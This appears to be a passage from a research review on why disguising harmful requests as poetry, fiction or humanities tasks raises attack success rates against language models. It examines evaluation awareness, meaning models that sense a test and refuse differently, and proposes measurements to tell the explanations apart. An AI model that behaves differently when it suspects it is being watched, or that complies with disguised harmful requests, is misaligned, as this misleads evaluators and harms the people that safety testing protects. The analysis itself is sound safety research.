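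It is hard to rule out that a model suspects a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal signs of evaluation awareness in six open-weight models with what the models wrote, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. The internal signs can also be misleading. Nayan and colleagues found that some models that seemed good at spotting tests were mostly recognising the format of benchmark questions. These models did no better than chance when test and non-test prompts each appeared both with and without that format.

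Whether disguising a request raises or lowers suspicion is still unclear, because none of these studies compared plain and disguised versions of the same harmful requests. The evidence suggests that a disguise doesn't reliably remove suspicion. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 adversarial prompts from FORTRESS, and it voiced suspicion in about a third of the runs. They had chosen the prompts that aroused the most suspicion, so the usual rate must be lower. In the DeepSeek model that Nayan and colleagues tested, calling a task hypothetical raised signs of evaluation awareness from 1.7% to 3.9% of runs, but refusals fell. If suspecting a test simply made the model refuse more, refusals would have risen.

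A disguise may matter more by changing what the model infers the test is about. Zhuang and Aranguri sorted the runs by the kind of test mentioned in Qwen3-32B's output.

| Suspicion voiced | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| A test of what it can do | 42.6% |
| A test of what it will refuse | 79.8% |

These are correlations, and the more obviously harmful prompts may have produced both the suspicion and the refusals. Still, a poem or a plot analysis could easily look like a test of skill. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found a related pattern when gpt-oss-120B took part in a classic psychology experiment on favouring one's own group. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups sounded real, but lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were openly fictional, perhaps because the name made the fictional task look like a harmless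 exercise.

A test effect is probably too small to explain most of the difference between plain and disguised prompts. The largest average differences were about 5 points in the controlled comparison and 13 in the uncontrolled one, while ASR rose by 35 points in verse and by more than 50 in the humanities benchmark. A test effect could still change the order of models with similar scores, since Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 moved in opposite directions.

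A model's size won't tell us how its refusal rate will change between contexts either. A larger model may be better at recognizing a harmful request disguised as fiction or roleplay, but it may also be better at noticing that it is being tested, and these could push its refusal rate in opposite directions. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that this awareness of being tested grew steadily with size across 15 models, though Nayan and colleagues found only weak growth.

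### Observations that would tell them apart

A few extra measurements on the same models and requests would separate most of these explanations.

| Measurement | Telling result |
|---|---|
| Ask the model in a new chat to explain what the disguised text requests | A wrong explanation points to poor comprehension |
| Ask it in another new chat whether the request is harmful | "No" points to mismatched generalization, while "yes" from a model that complied points to competing objectives |
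| Send harmless requests in the same form | Frequent refusals mean the model is reacting to the form |
| Grade the practical help that the answer adds to the prompt | Little added help means the ASR overstates the harm |
| Measure suspicion of a test in the plain and disguised versions | A test effect needs suspicion to change along with refusals |

The second measurement can mislead because asking about harm draws attention to it, so a model may answer "yes" even if it did not detect the harm when it responded to the request. For open-weight models, researchers can instead check the internal harm pattern while the model is responding, then strengthen it to see whether refusals return. If they do, the harm signal was too weak; otherwise, the signal was probably already there and something else outweighed it.

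Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2-exp would be a good pair to test first, because their ranking reversed between prose and verse. If Grok 4 were at least as good as DeepSeek's model at explaining harmless poems by the model that wrote the attack poems, a better understanding of those poems wouldn't account for DeepSeek's much higher attack success rate.
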